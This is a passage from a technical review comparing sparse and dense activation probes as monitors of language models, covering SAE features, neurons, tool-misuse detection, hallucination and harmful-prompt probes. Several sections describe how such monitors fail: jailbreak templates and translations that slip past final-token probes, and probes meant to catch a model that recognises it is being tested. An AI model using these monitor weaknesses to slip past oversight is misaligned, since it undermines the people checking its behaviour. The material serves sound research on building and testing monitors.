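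A feature can score highly on a task without representing the right concept. One that seemed to respond to mathematical and programming notation scored about 0.99 on three datasets of news topics, apparently because it tracked the length of the text. Another scored 0.82 at telling AI-written text from human text, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers also ran logistic regression on the raw activations over 2.8 million tokens of other text, looked at where it scored highest, and found that it had picked up the same cue. The problem could therefore be found without the feature, though the feature made it quicker to spot.

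### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

If the statistical argument for sparse probes is right, they should do best when examples are scarce. The researchers tried 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024, and SAE probes brought no average improvement at any of them. The results at the smallest sizes are weak evidence either way, because several methods often had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. At larger sizes, the result fits the earlier calculation that an L2 penalty can bring a dense probe's effective dimension close to that of 16 SAE features, so the dense probe may not have needed many more examples.

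SAE probes also gave no average gain when the classes were imbalanced. This held at every ratio tested, from 5 to 95 percent positive examples, though the procedure picked SAE probes more often at the extremes. Even 5 percent is a high rate for what most deployed monitors are meant to detect, so this was a weak test of how the probes handle rare events.

To test label noise, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because the flips also corrupted the validation data, the researchers dropped the selection procedure and compared a dense logistic regression probe with a 128-feature SAE probe from the smallest dictionary. The dense probe was better on average, and the SAE probe's performance dropped more as the noise grew. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, with a dictionary of about 128,000 features, SAE probes also gave no average benefit with normal, scarce, unbalanced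 or noisy data, although they did clearly better on a few datasets.

The most encouraging result for very small probes came from CoLA, a standard but flawed dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature from the million-feature dictionary responded to ungrammatical text and reached an AUROC of 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes were sentences like "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority verdict as the corrected label. By that standard, 25 percent of the original labels were wrong.

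They then trained three probes on the original labels and tested them against the corrected ones. The single feature, a 128-feature probe and logistic regression on raw activations were about equally accurate overall, but on the sentences whose original labels were wrong, the single feature did best and logistic regression did worst. A probe that learns only one weight and a constant has almost no capacity to learn mistakes in its training labels. But if overall accuracy was the same, the single feature must have done somewhat worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

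It is unclear why the random flips gave sparse probes no such advantage. Those tests used 128 features instead of one, which may be enough to learn some errors. CoLA's errors may also follow patterns that a dense probe can learn, whereas random errors tend to cancel out. Finding the bad labels did not require an SAE, because when the researchers checked the sentences where logistic regression disagreed most confidently with CoLA, most of those labels were also wrong.

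### A living-room feature that ignored French

For eight datasets, the researchers tested the probes on altered text, such as translations. They couldn't use a validation set of unaltered text to choose the best method for altered text, so they again compared one SAE probe directly with a dense logistic-regression probe. The dense probe usually transferred better.

The living-room dataset shows one way a sparse probe can fail. The best feature for this dataset had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after they were translated into French. When the researchers then translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate but omitted this dependence on language.

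They also tested whether irrelevant features caused the poor transfer. For three datasets on which SAE probes transferred badly, they took the top eight features and had a language model describe each one. OpenAI's o1 model then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to lower the rank of any feature that seemed likely to fail on the altered text. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC on that text by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a task about whether a passage answers a question. Pruning failed on a task about politicians, which seemed to need all eight features. The gains are small compared with a fall from 0.99 to 0.64, so the main problem was that the relevant feature had stopped working, not that irrelevant features were included.

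The ranking also showed that someone who prunes a monitor by reading feature descriptions could discard the feature that scores best on a test. The feature that o1 ranked last, described as laboratory equipment and materials, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.648. Its description may have been wrong, or the French test may have had its own accidental cue.

### How pooling changes the result

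In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes did slightly better than dense ones on their synthetic questions about biological weapons. They took the maximum of each SAE feature over all the tokens in a prompt, and did the same with each coordinate of h for the dense probe. Taking the maximum this way puts the dense probe at a serious disadvantage.

A two-coordinate example shows why. Suppose a prompt has two harmless tokens with activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a harmful token would have the activation (1, −1). A probe with weights (1, −1) scores the harmless tokens 0 and the harmful one 2. If we take the maximum of each coordinate before applying the probe, the prompt becomes (1, 1) and scores 0 whether or not the harmful token is present. An SAE feature that points along (1, −1) avoids this problem because its maximum over the tokens is positive if the harmful token is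 present and zero if it isn't. Taking the maximum of each coordinate works when each one represents something on its own, which the coordinates of the residual stream usually don't.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better dense baseline. When all probes used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of datasets. When the SAE probes could take maxima over all tokens and the dense probes still used only the last one, that share rose to 19.6 percent. The researchers then added a dense attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. With both sides able to choose between last-token and pooled versions, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent.

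These percentages come from few datasets. The paper describes a random sample of 60, but its detailed results list 46, and the three win rates match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. On one hate-speech dataset, last-token logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.72, the best pooled SAE probe 0.79 and the attention probe 0.81. Most of the apparent benefit of SAE features on that dataset came from reading the whole text instead of only the last token.

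The same problem affects a more favourable study. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 models on tasks that included jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages. They summed each SAE feature's activations over all tokens, set each total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression. Their SAE probes reached a macro F1 above 0.8 and beat probes on raw activations. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and macro F1 is its average over the classes.) But the raw-activation probes read only the last token, so the gain may come from the features, from pooling over tokens, or from both. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same conversion to ones and zeros, and it made their pooled SAE probes worse.

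The probes that Gallifant and colleagues recommend are also large. They use every feature in a dictionary of at least 16,000, so their results are evidence about SAE features in general, not about short lists of them.

### Ten features or a thousand

Tillman and Mossing were more positive about SAE probes. Given enough training data, their SAE probes, which took the maximum of each feature over all tokens, generally beat last-token probes on raw activations. They used a version of GPT-4o and four tasks: detecting harassment and detecting violence in expert-labelled passages, detecting wrong answers to short factual questions, and judging the sentiment of film reviews.

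Using about 1,000 features was close to the best choice for every size of training set, but performance did not depend much on the number of features. For harassment, 10 features were competitive with 1,000 when the researchers used all their training data. This is the best evidence so far that a list of features short enough to read can work on a real moderation task in a commercial model. However, the result covers only one category, with 149 positive and 373 negative test passages. At that size, an AUROC of around 0.9 has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so a small difference between 10 and 1,000 features would be hard to detect.

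The advantage seems to have come mainly from the dictionary, which supplied good axes along which to take maxima. When the researchers removed the activation function, so that each feature's value became a linear function of h, and took maxima over tokens as before, performance hardly changed. Neither the thresholds nor the sparsity of the features at each token mattered much. At a single token, an SAE probe without thresholds is just a dense linear probe, but taking maxima over tokens makes it different because each feature can have its maximum at a different token.

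Film reviews were an exception that supports this explanation. With little training data, SAE probes that took maxima across tokens did worse on that task than both last-token probes and SAE probes that read only the last token. The researchers suspect that the last token already summarises a review's sentiment, so the other tokens mostly add noise.

Another of their methods got a similar benefit without an SAE. They added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a dense probe on the last token of the combined text, where the question made the model gather the relevant information. The method needed fewer examples than the SAE probe and roughly matched it when data were plentiful. It takes more compute to run, because the model must process the passage again with the question attached.

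Tillman and Mossing trained harassment and violence probes on one kind of passage and tested them on another, switching either between English and other languages or between single messages and longer conversations. In two of the four cases, SAE probes transferred worse than ordinary last-token probes with the same score on familiar data. Both cases involved a change of language, which also disabled the living-room feature. Probes with an added question did at least as well as ordinary ones in all four cases.

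### Why the two studies disagree

Pooling probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token in their main experiments, and their SAE win rate rose about ninefold when they allowed the SAE probes to take maxima across tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that their SAE probes did much worse with only the last token. They also didn't try an attention probe on the raw activations, the baseline that cut the SAE win rate by more than half in the other study. Tillman and Mossing's results therefore show that pooled SAE features beat an unpooled dense probe, but not that SAE features beat a dense probe that also uses the whole passage.

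The tasks matter for the same reason. Moderation passages are often hundreds of tokens long, and the harassment may appear anywhere in them. Many of the 113 datasets use short texts, some only a name, for which the last token may be enough.

The dictionaries also differed. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens of ordinary text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat, while Gemma Scope's are general-purpose. Training on chat may have produced better features for the kinds of abuse that turn up in conversations, but neither study varied only the dictionary, so it is hard to say how much this contributed. Dictionary size alone seems an unlikely explanation, because it made little difference on the 113 datasets.

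### Accuracy at 1, 20 and 100 features

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested probes with the same values of k on eight models. They trained their own dictionaries and used four tasks: film-review sentiment, product-review sentiment, news topics and emotions. They averaged each feature over up to 64 tokens and chose features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a feature is active reduces uncertainty about the label. The dense probes used the whole activation vector, averaged over the same tokens. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four tasks.

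| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 55.6% | 73.7% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 59.7% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2% | 80.5% | 83.9% | 86.0% |
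| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 83.9% | 86.4% |

The first 20 features account for most of the improvement. Going from 20 to 100 adds about three or four points. The gap that remains with 100 features is 1.0 to 1.4 points for the three smallest models (GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B) and 2.1 to 4.2 points for the five larger ones.

The averages understate how well small probes would do as a typical monitor, because two of the four tasks have more than two possible answers, and one feature can't do much to separate six emotions. With 20 features, probes on Gemma-2-9B scored 91 percent on film reviews and 90 percent on product reviews, which are yes-or-no tasks, but only 79 percent on news topics and 59 percent on emotions. The choice of features also matters, since 20 features picked at random averaged 47 percent.

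Pooling again affected accuracy more than the number of features, k. When the 20-feature probe for Gemma-2-9B used only the last token, its average accuracy fell from 79.8 to 69.1 percent. This 10.7-point drop is larger than the 6.6-point gap between the 20-feature probe and the dense probe, and the same is true for all eight models.

The study mainly examines a flaw in how SAEs represent activations. A few extremely large values can account for almost all the variance in h, and an SAE may use many features to reproduce them. Delisle and Tan removed the direction with the most variance before training new dictionaries. This greatly changed which features seemed important and whether they reappeared in a second training run, which matters for auditing, but it changed the average accuracy of 20-feature probes by less than one point in every model. The flaw therefore doesn't explain why small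 probes are less accurate than dense ones. The gap might instead come from weak dictionaries, which had only four features for each coordinate of h and were trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text.

In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tried to build a dictionary whose features work better in probes that use only a few of them. Their SAE learns a linear transformation of the activations along with the features, and it uses the same directions to detect features and to reconstruct the activation. They tested probes with 1 to 32 features on two layers of Gemma-2-2B. On 36 tasks from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, the new features outperformed those from the other available dictionaries of the same size. On the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the gains were marginal.

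The paper's results don't fully support its claim that improved SAEs have addressed the earlier objections to SAE probes. Its curves for "dense activations" come from probes limited to as many raw coordinates as the SAE probes use features. A probe that reads 16 coordinates of the residual stream is not hard to beat, and the curves don't show how close the new features come to a probe that reads all 2,304.

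### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a real language model, so when an SAE probe performs poorly, the dictionary may be bad or the concept may not be a simple direction. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes the second possibility by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. Some concepts tend to occur together, some occur only when a broader concept is present, and some are much rarer than others. On average, 34 of the concepts are active at once.

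Among sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 4,096 features, the best type had an average F1 of about 0.88 when each feature was scored as a detector for the concept it matched best. Logistic regression on the full activations, trained with the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. Letting more features be active at once raised the SAEs' recall but lowered their precision, so no setting matched logistic regression.

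This compares a single feature learned without labels to a 768-weight probe trained on labeled data, and the two averages cover somewhat different concepts. The benchmark didn't test whether a probe on five or ten features could match the 768-weight probe, which is the question that matters most for a small monitor. It shows that a single SAE feature can be an unreliable detector of its own concept even when every concept is a straight line in activation space. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this partly to dictionaries with fewer features than there are concepts, which encourages features to mix concepts that occur together. Real dictionaries probably also have too few features to cover every concept.

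### Stopping at 95 percent

If accuracy rises smoothly with k, choosing k requires a rule. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, takes the smallest k whose probe reaches 95 percent of the accuracy of a probe on all the SAE features. Baker developed this method for an image generator, to find features that could add an object to a picture or remove one. The method ranks the features and then runs a binary search over k from 1 to 64, which assumes that accuracy never falls as k grows. If no k in that range reaches the target, the method uses 64.

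With the dense probe as the reference, the rule would choose a k between 21 and 100 for the language-model tasks that Delisle and Tan tested. In all eight models, 20 features reached between 91 and 94 percent of the dense probe's average accuracy, and 100 features reached at least 95 percent. Any k in that range is more than the 16 features that Kantamneni and colleagues considered easy to interpret.

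A dense probe is a safer reference than a probe on all the SAE features. If the dictionary lacks a concept, a probe on the whole dictionary will also do badly, and a small probe can reach 95 percent of that poor score.

The rule also allows a large increase in errors. If the full probe is 98 percent accurate, a small one passes at 93.1 percent, with more than three times as many mistakes. When harmful prompts are rare, accuracy is a nearly useless target. If 1 percent of prompts are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate and passes without using any features.

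Even with balanced classes, the rule can stop too early for a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms. In the earlier model of features whose noise has a correlation of 0.1, the rule stops at 16 features, which give 89.7 percent accuracy, compared with the best possible 94.3 percent. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, those 16 features catch 58 percent of harmful prompts, while an unlimited number would catch 80 percent.

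The rule also doesn't test anything outside the data used to choose k. It would probably have accepted the living-room feature on its own, since that feature was almost perfect in English, but a monitor using it alone would have missed the phrase in French.

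## Comparisons using single neurons, directions and token positions

Unlike a probe on SAE features, a probe on neurons isn't limited by a dictionary, because the language model computes every neuron's activation anyway. Gurnee and colleagues introduced this kind of sparse probing in 2023. They trained probes on seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to recognise more than 100 properties of text, such as whether a passage is in French, whether a word is a verb and whether a name belongs to an athlete.

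For each layer, they kept the 1,024 neurons with the largest gap between their average activations on positive and negative examples. They fitted a logistic regression to those neurons, discarded the ones with the smallest weights and refitted, repeating this until the number of neurons, k, had fallen from 256 to 1. In a separate test of small values of k, the single neuron with the largest gap had an average F1 of 0.83 at the best layer for each property, and the top eight had 0.89. Eight neurons picked at random from the shortlist reached 0.76.

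These averages hide large differences between properties. Some neurons responded to French text and almost nothing else. Neurons that responded to the phrase "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of three of them separated the phrase almost perfectly from the other word combinations. Telling true statements from false ones took far more neurons, with accuracy rising until it reached 90 percent at about 1,024 neurons. Of the properties studied, this is the closest to what a deception monitor would need to detect, but the researchers suspected that even this probe had learned to detect unexpected words instead of falsehood.

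More recent work also suggests that neurons are worth considering alongside SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

### Three ways to misuse a tool

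In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) used sparse probing to look for three mistakes that a monitor might be built to catch in models that call software tools such as search engines: calling a tool when none applies, omitting a call that the task requires, and making a suitable call with wrong arguments. They applied their method, PRISMS, to six models: Qwen3 in four sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

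The labels came from the models' own mistakes. For unnecessary and omitted calls, the researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt. The probe uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it cannot distinguish between the eight responses. The researchers therefore labelled a prompt as a failure if all eight responses failed and as correct if all eight were correct, and excluded the rest. For Qwen3-4B's unnecessary calls, this removed 22 of the 177 test prompts and left 36 failures and 119 correct cases. The excluded prompts, which the model got right only some of the time, are probably the hardest to classify, so the published scores may be higher than a monitor would achieve on all prompts.

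Wrong arguments needed a different procedure, because they appear only after the model has written a call. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt, compared the arguments in each call with a reference answer, and averaged each neuron's values over the tokens of the call.

To choose candidate neurons, they measured how much each one adds to the residual stream. Neuron i adds its activation aᵢ times a fixed output vector vᵢ, so the size of its contribution is |aᵢ|·‖vᵢ‖. They averaged this size over failures and separately over correct cases, ranked the neurons of all layers together, and merged the top 3 percent of the two lists. This left between 5,587 and 30,556 neurons, depending on the model and the failure. Neurons that contribute a lot rank high whether or not they distinguish failures from correct cases.

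A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then picked out the neurons that do distinguish them. Its input for each neuron was

zᵢ = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖ / ‖total MLP output of the layer‖

which keeps the sign of the activation. The fitted probes kept 10 to 110 neurons for omitted calls, 21 to 107 for unnecessary calls and 255 to 742 for wrong arguments.

### How few neurons were enough

In a separate search over all neurons, without the 3 percent shortlist, Ke and colleagues found that even smaller probes were sufficient: one or two neurons for omitted calls, 2 to 16 for unnecessary calls and about 128 for wrong arguments. They counted a probe as sufficient if its AUROC was at least 95 percent of the full set's, a criterion that is lenient in the same way as Baker's rule for accuracy.

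They also shortened the list of candidate neurons and refitted the probes. The table gives the AUROC for the full list of thousands of neurons and for the shorter lists.

| Model | Unnecessary calls, full list | 35–52 neurons | Omitted calls, full list | 37–59 neurons | Wrong arguments, full list | 119–169 neurons | 28–43 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.889 | 0.846 | 0.764 |
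| Qwen3-4B | 0.994 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 0.841 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.995 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.895 | 0.857 | 0.823 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.856 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.895 | 0.972 | 0.856 | 0.826 | 0.809 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.908 | 0.966 | 0.927 | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.816 | 0.765 |

On the Qwen models, a few dozen neurons were nearly as good as thousands for the two decisions about whether to call a tool. For wrong arguments, the shortest lists lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.13. The results for Llama and Gemma are less regular: two scores rise by 0.06 or more on the shorter list, and one falls by 0.12. Each figure comes from one fit on one split of the data, without a confidence interval, so some of these differences are probably noise.

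The difference between the tasks makes sense, because a model that is about to call a tool has to represent that decision before it writes the first word, but it need not represent that an argument is wrong. If it did, it might not have made the mistake. The tasks also differed across layers in Qwen3-4B. A probe for omitted calls reached an AUROC of 1.00 at layer 21 of 36 and stayed there, while a probe for wrong arguments scored between 0.85 and 0.89 at every layer.

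### Sparse probes against dense ones

The researchers compared their probes with two earlier dense methods on Qwen3-4B, using the same data. The second row uses a separate benchmark for judging whether a task needs any tool.

| Task | Sparse probe | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary calls | 0.994 (51 inputs) | 0.978 (linear, last prompt token) |
| Whether a tool is needed | 0.934 (151 inputs) | 0.880 (linear, 94,720 inputs) |
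| Wrong arguments | 0.886 (330 inputs) | 0.869 (linear, 92,160 inputs) |
| Wrong arguments | 0.886 (330 inputs) | 0.856 (small neural network, 7,680 inputs) |

The largest gap, 0.934 for the sparse probe against 0.880 for the dense one, is due more to the training data than to the activations. The dense probe read the residual stream at all layers, so it had about 100 times as many inputs as its 900 training examples. It fitted those examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998. The sparse probe performed better with few examples, as theory predicts. A dense probe on one well-chosen layer, with a carefully tuned penalty, would have been a stronger baseline. Ke and colleagues warn that the comparison does not show that dense probes are weak in general.

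The sparse probe's result for wrong arguments is also less favourable than its overall score suggests. It beat the neural network on one of the three datasets (0.905 against 0.869) but lost on the other two (0.817 against 0.863, and 0.823 against 0.846). Its overall lead seems to come from the combined score also comparing calls from different datasets. For this model, about 10 percent of the calls in one dataset had wrong arguments, compared with 37 and 49 percent in the others, so a probe can improve its combined score by recognising which dataset a call came from.

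### Random neurons do almost as well

Random neurons can work almost as well as selected ones, so detecting an omitted call with two neurons doesn't by itself show that the model has special neurons for that decision. Ke and colleagues replaced their selected neurons with random ones, taking the same number from each layer. With the full lists, the random neurons' AUROC was within 0.011 of the selected neurons'. Even short random lists worked well for decisions about calling a tool. On Qwen3-4B, which has 350,208 neurons, 45 random ones had an average AUROC of 0.989 for unnecessary calls, compared with 0.996 for the selected ones.

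These probes can be small because thousands of neurons carry nearly the same signal, so almost any few dozen are enough. This is the case, in the earlier model of features with correlated noise, where adding features soon stops helping. Changing the activations of the neurons that the probe weighted most heavily also had no clearer effect on the language model's behaviour than changing control neurons.

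The test prompts may explain some of the redundancy. Half of the prompts that tested for unnecessary calls offered the model no tool, and the other half offered one unsuitable tool. Without steering, Qwen3-4B made 48 unnecessary calls on these prompts, 47 of them when it had no tool. A rule that flagged every prompt without a tool would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.83. Many neurons probably respond to something as obvious as a missing tool list, but that alone would not produce an AUROC of 0.99.

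Selection improved detection of wrong arguments, the hardest of the three tasks. The 152 selected candidates reached an AUROC of 0.841, while ten random sets of the same size averaged 0.801 and none exceeded 0.825. The researchers conclude that short lists have no advantage over random ones, but these figures contradict that for this task.

Studies of hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, have found similar redundancy. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) ranked neurons at the last prompt token of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Random sets of neurons were competitive with selected ones except when the sets were very small. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, a 2026 study of medical questions, random sets of neurons had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.86. Redundancy may also explain why monitors can sometimes use individual coordinates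 of the residual stream, even though those coordinates have no special meaning. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports that 45 to 62 of 9,216 coordinates were enough to identify AI-written text with 86.5 to 97.2 percent accuracy, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 percent for a dense probe.

The number of neurons that an L1 penalty keeps is not a reliable measure of how many a task needs. The probes in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) had two to nine neurons, while the L1 probes in *Readable but Not Controllable* kept 1,619 to 3,806. The count depends on the strength of the penalty and the training examples as well as on the property being probed. When many neurons are interchangeable, the penalty also keeps some and drops others more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected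 in Gemma 3 4B, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out.

Their results also varied widely between datasets, even with the same method and model. In Gemma 3 4B, eight neurons detected wrong answers to biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.97. Nine neurons reached 0.81 on general trivia, and four reached 0.63 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. As in the tool study, the researchers excluded questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time.

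### One direction against 1,024 coordinates

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested an even simpler monitor on Qwen3-0.6B, using it to tell mathematical problems from factual recall questions, with 200 examples of each. Nabi subtracted the average activation for recall questions from the average for mathematical problems and scored each prompt by how far its activation lay along the resulting direction. At the best layer, this gave an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.75 percent, or one mistake in 400. A logistic regression on all 1,024 coordinates did exactly as well.

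The dense probe also reads a single direction, so the comparison shows only that the direction was easy to find. Computing two averages worked as well for finding it as fitting 1,024 weights.

The task was also very easy. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.991. The direction already scored about 0.992 at the earliest layer, so vocabulary could account for most of the result. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether one direction would be enough to detect deception or a faulty tool call, which seldom have such a distinctive vocabulary.

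Nabi then repeated the analysis on a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. A newly fitted direction still separated the two groups perfectly, but its average cosine similarity to the old one was only 0.45 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A one-direction monitor may therefore need refitting whenever its model is trained further.

### Reading before the model has decided

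The number of neurons a monitor needs also depends on when it reads them. Qwen3 models can optionally write out their reasoning before acting. With this option on, Ke and colleagues found that a probe for unnecessary calls on Qwen3-1.7B worked best just before the reasoning ended, where it used 38 neurons and had an average precision of 1.00. (Average precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient.) When they read the neurons at least 100 tokens earlier in the reasoning, average precision fell to 0.90 and the number of neurons rose to 714.

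The penalty left 714 neurons, but a smaller set might have done as well. Even so, the trend is that the signal is weaker before the model settles on an action, and the probe has to collect it from more neurons. An operator who wants an early warning may have to accept a larger, less accurate monitor.

On Qwen3-4B, the average precision for unnecessary calls was 0.08 at the end of the prompt and 0.68 at the end of the reasoning. For omitted calls, it rose only from 0.83 to 0.95, so the prompt's last activation already contained much of the information about that decision. The figures for unnecessary calls are probably based on very few failures, because reasoning cut the rate of such calls from 30 percent to 0.7 percent.

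Probes can do worse when they read later tokens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes probes meant to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test. The best probe read the token just before the reasoning began and had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four benchmarks. At later tokens in the reasoning, scores fell to near chance on two of the benchmarks but rose on another.

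Sometimes a monitor needs to read more than one token position. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B did better at a counting task when it had 100 filler tokens, such as the names of animals, before answering. A probe on one filler token detected no meaningful signal, but probes on activations averaged over all of them did. Reading more neurons at one position would not have made up for leaving out the others.

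### What the final token misses

Many safety probes read only the activation at the last token of the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested how much such probes miss on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. Doda trained the probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. Each probe compressed the activation to 64 numbers before classifying it. Doda then tested the probes on new harmful requests, first as written and then inside jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play or other distracting instructions.

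The probes caught about 95 percent of the plain requests but far fewer of the same requests inside templates. They also raised many false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table compares the probes with a method that reads the user's whole message.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught, final token | Jailbreaks caught, whole message | XSTest false alarms, final token | XSTest false alarms, whole message |
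|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

Making the final-token probe larger did not solve the problem. When Doda widened it from 64 to 1,024 numbers, the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 72.2 to 78.0 percent on Llama and from 86.9 to 87.6 percent on Mistral, but fell from 63.6 to 55.7 percent on OLMo3. Doda trained the wider probes on the same plain prompts, so the training did not reward using the directions that distinguish jailbreaks.

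Doda next applied the same probes to earlier tokens. In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, the original request could be located inside the template, and in all of them the probe's score was high at the request and low at the end. But the probes also gave a high score somewhere in every XSTest prompt, so a monitor that took the maximum over all tokens would have flagged all the harmless prompts too. Because these probes were trained only on final tokens, their scores elsewhere are hard to interpret. Probes trained for pooling, which matter most for long inputs, might not have this problem.

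The whole-message method tracks how the activations change from token to token. It reduces each activation to its first 64 principal components and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Each hidden Markov model treats a message as a sequence of moves between two hidden states, each with its own typical activations. The score is the difference between the message's log-likelihoods under the two models, divided by the number of tokens. Across the three language models, this method caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the final-token probes missed, although both were trained on the same plain prompts.

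The method may have detected the templates around the jailbreaks instead of the harmful requests, since the XSTest prompts had no templates. Testing harmless requests inside the same templates would help to distinguish these explanations. Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose missed jailbreaks, not as a finished monitor, and lists tests with jailbreaks of controlled length as future work. The method stores about as many numbers as the first layer of the 64-number probe, roughly 262,000 for a model with 4,096 coordinates, but it has to process every token of the message instead of one.

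## Tests on unfamiliar data

Doda's probes were trained without any jailbreak templates, and they missed many of the templates they were later tested on. Every monitor in use receives unfamiliar inputs like these, and much of the case for small monitors rests on the hope that a few features will handle them better than a whole activation vector. Kantamneni and colleagues found little support for that hope when they tested probes on altered texts, as did Tillman and Mossing when they changed the language. The most disputed test came from Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had expected sparse probes to do best.

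### Harmful intent in new disguises

Smith and colleagues trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for something harmful. A prompt kept its harmful label even if it contained a jailbreak that made the model comply. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The unfamiliar test data came from three other sources: AdvBench, another set of harmful requests; a set of prompts that sound toxic and that models often refuse by mistake; and an internal set of chat data.

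The researchers then disguised some of the prompts. They used four jailbreaks in training and kept two others for the test. They also made difficult harmless examples by surrounding a harmful text with an instruction that made the request harmless. In training, the model had to count the text's words or ignore the text as one item in a list. In the test, it had to repeat the text in capitals or give synonyms for its key words. Where they had jailbreaks of different strengths, they trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. This gave them 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts.

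On the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, a dense linear probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Using five features made up most of that shortfall, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set. These small probes were also nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did clearly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts. Choosing features by the difference between their average values in the two classes worked about as well as choosing them with an L1 penalty, so the selection method probably did not cause the weaker results. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the small probes and the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts.

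To separate the effect of the number of features from that of the dictionary's quality, the researchers also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These probes can use every feature but lack whatever the SAE failed to capture. They scored 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations when the test prompts were familiar, and 0.048 lower when they were unfamiliar. With the SAEs that had extra chat training, the losses were 0.0024 and 0.039. Part of the problem therefore lay in the dictionary, and a test on familiar data would hardly have shown it. A likely reason is that familiar prompts contain many cues to the right answer, so a probe can lose some of them and still score well. Fewer of those cues work on unfamiliar prompts, so losing some matters more.

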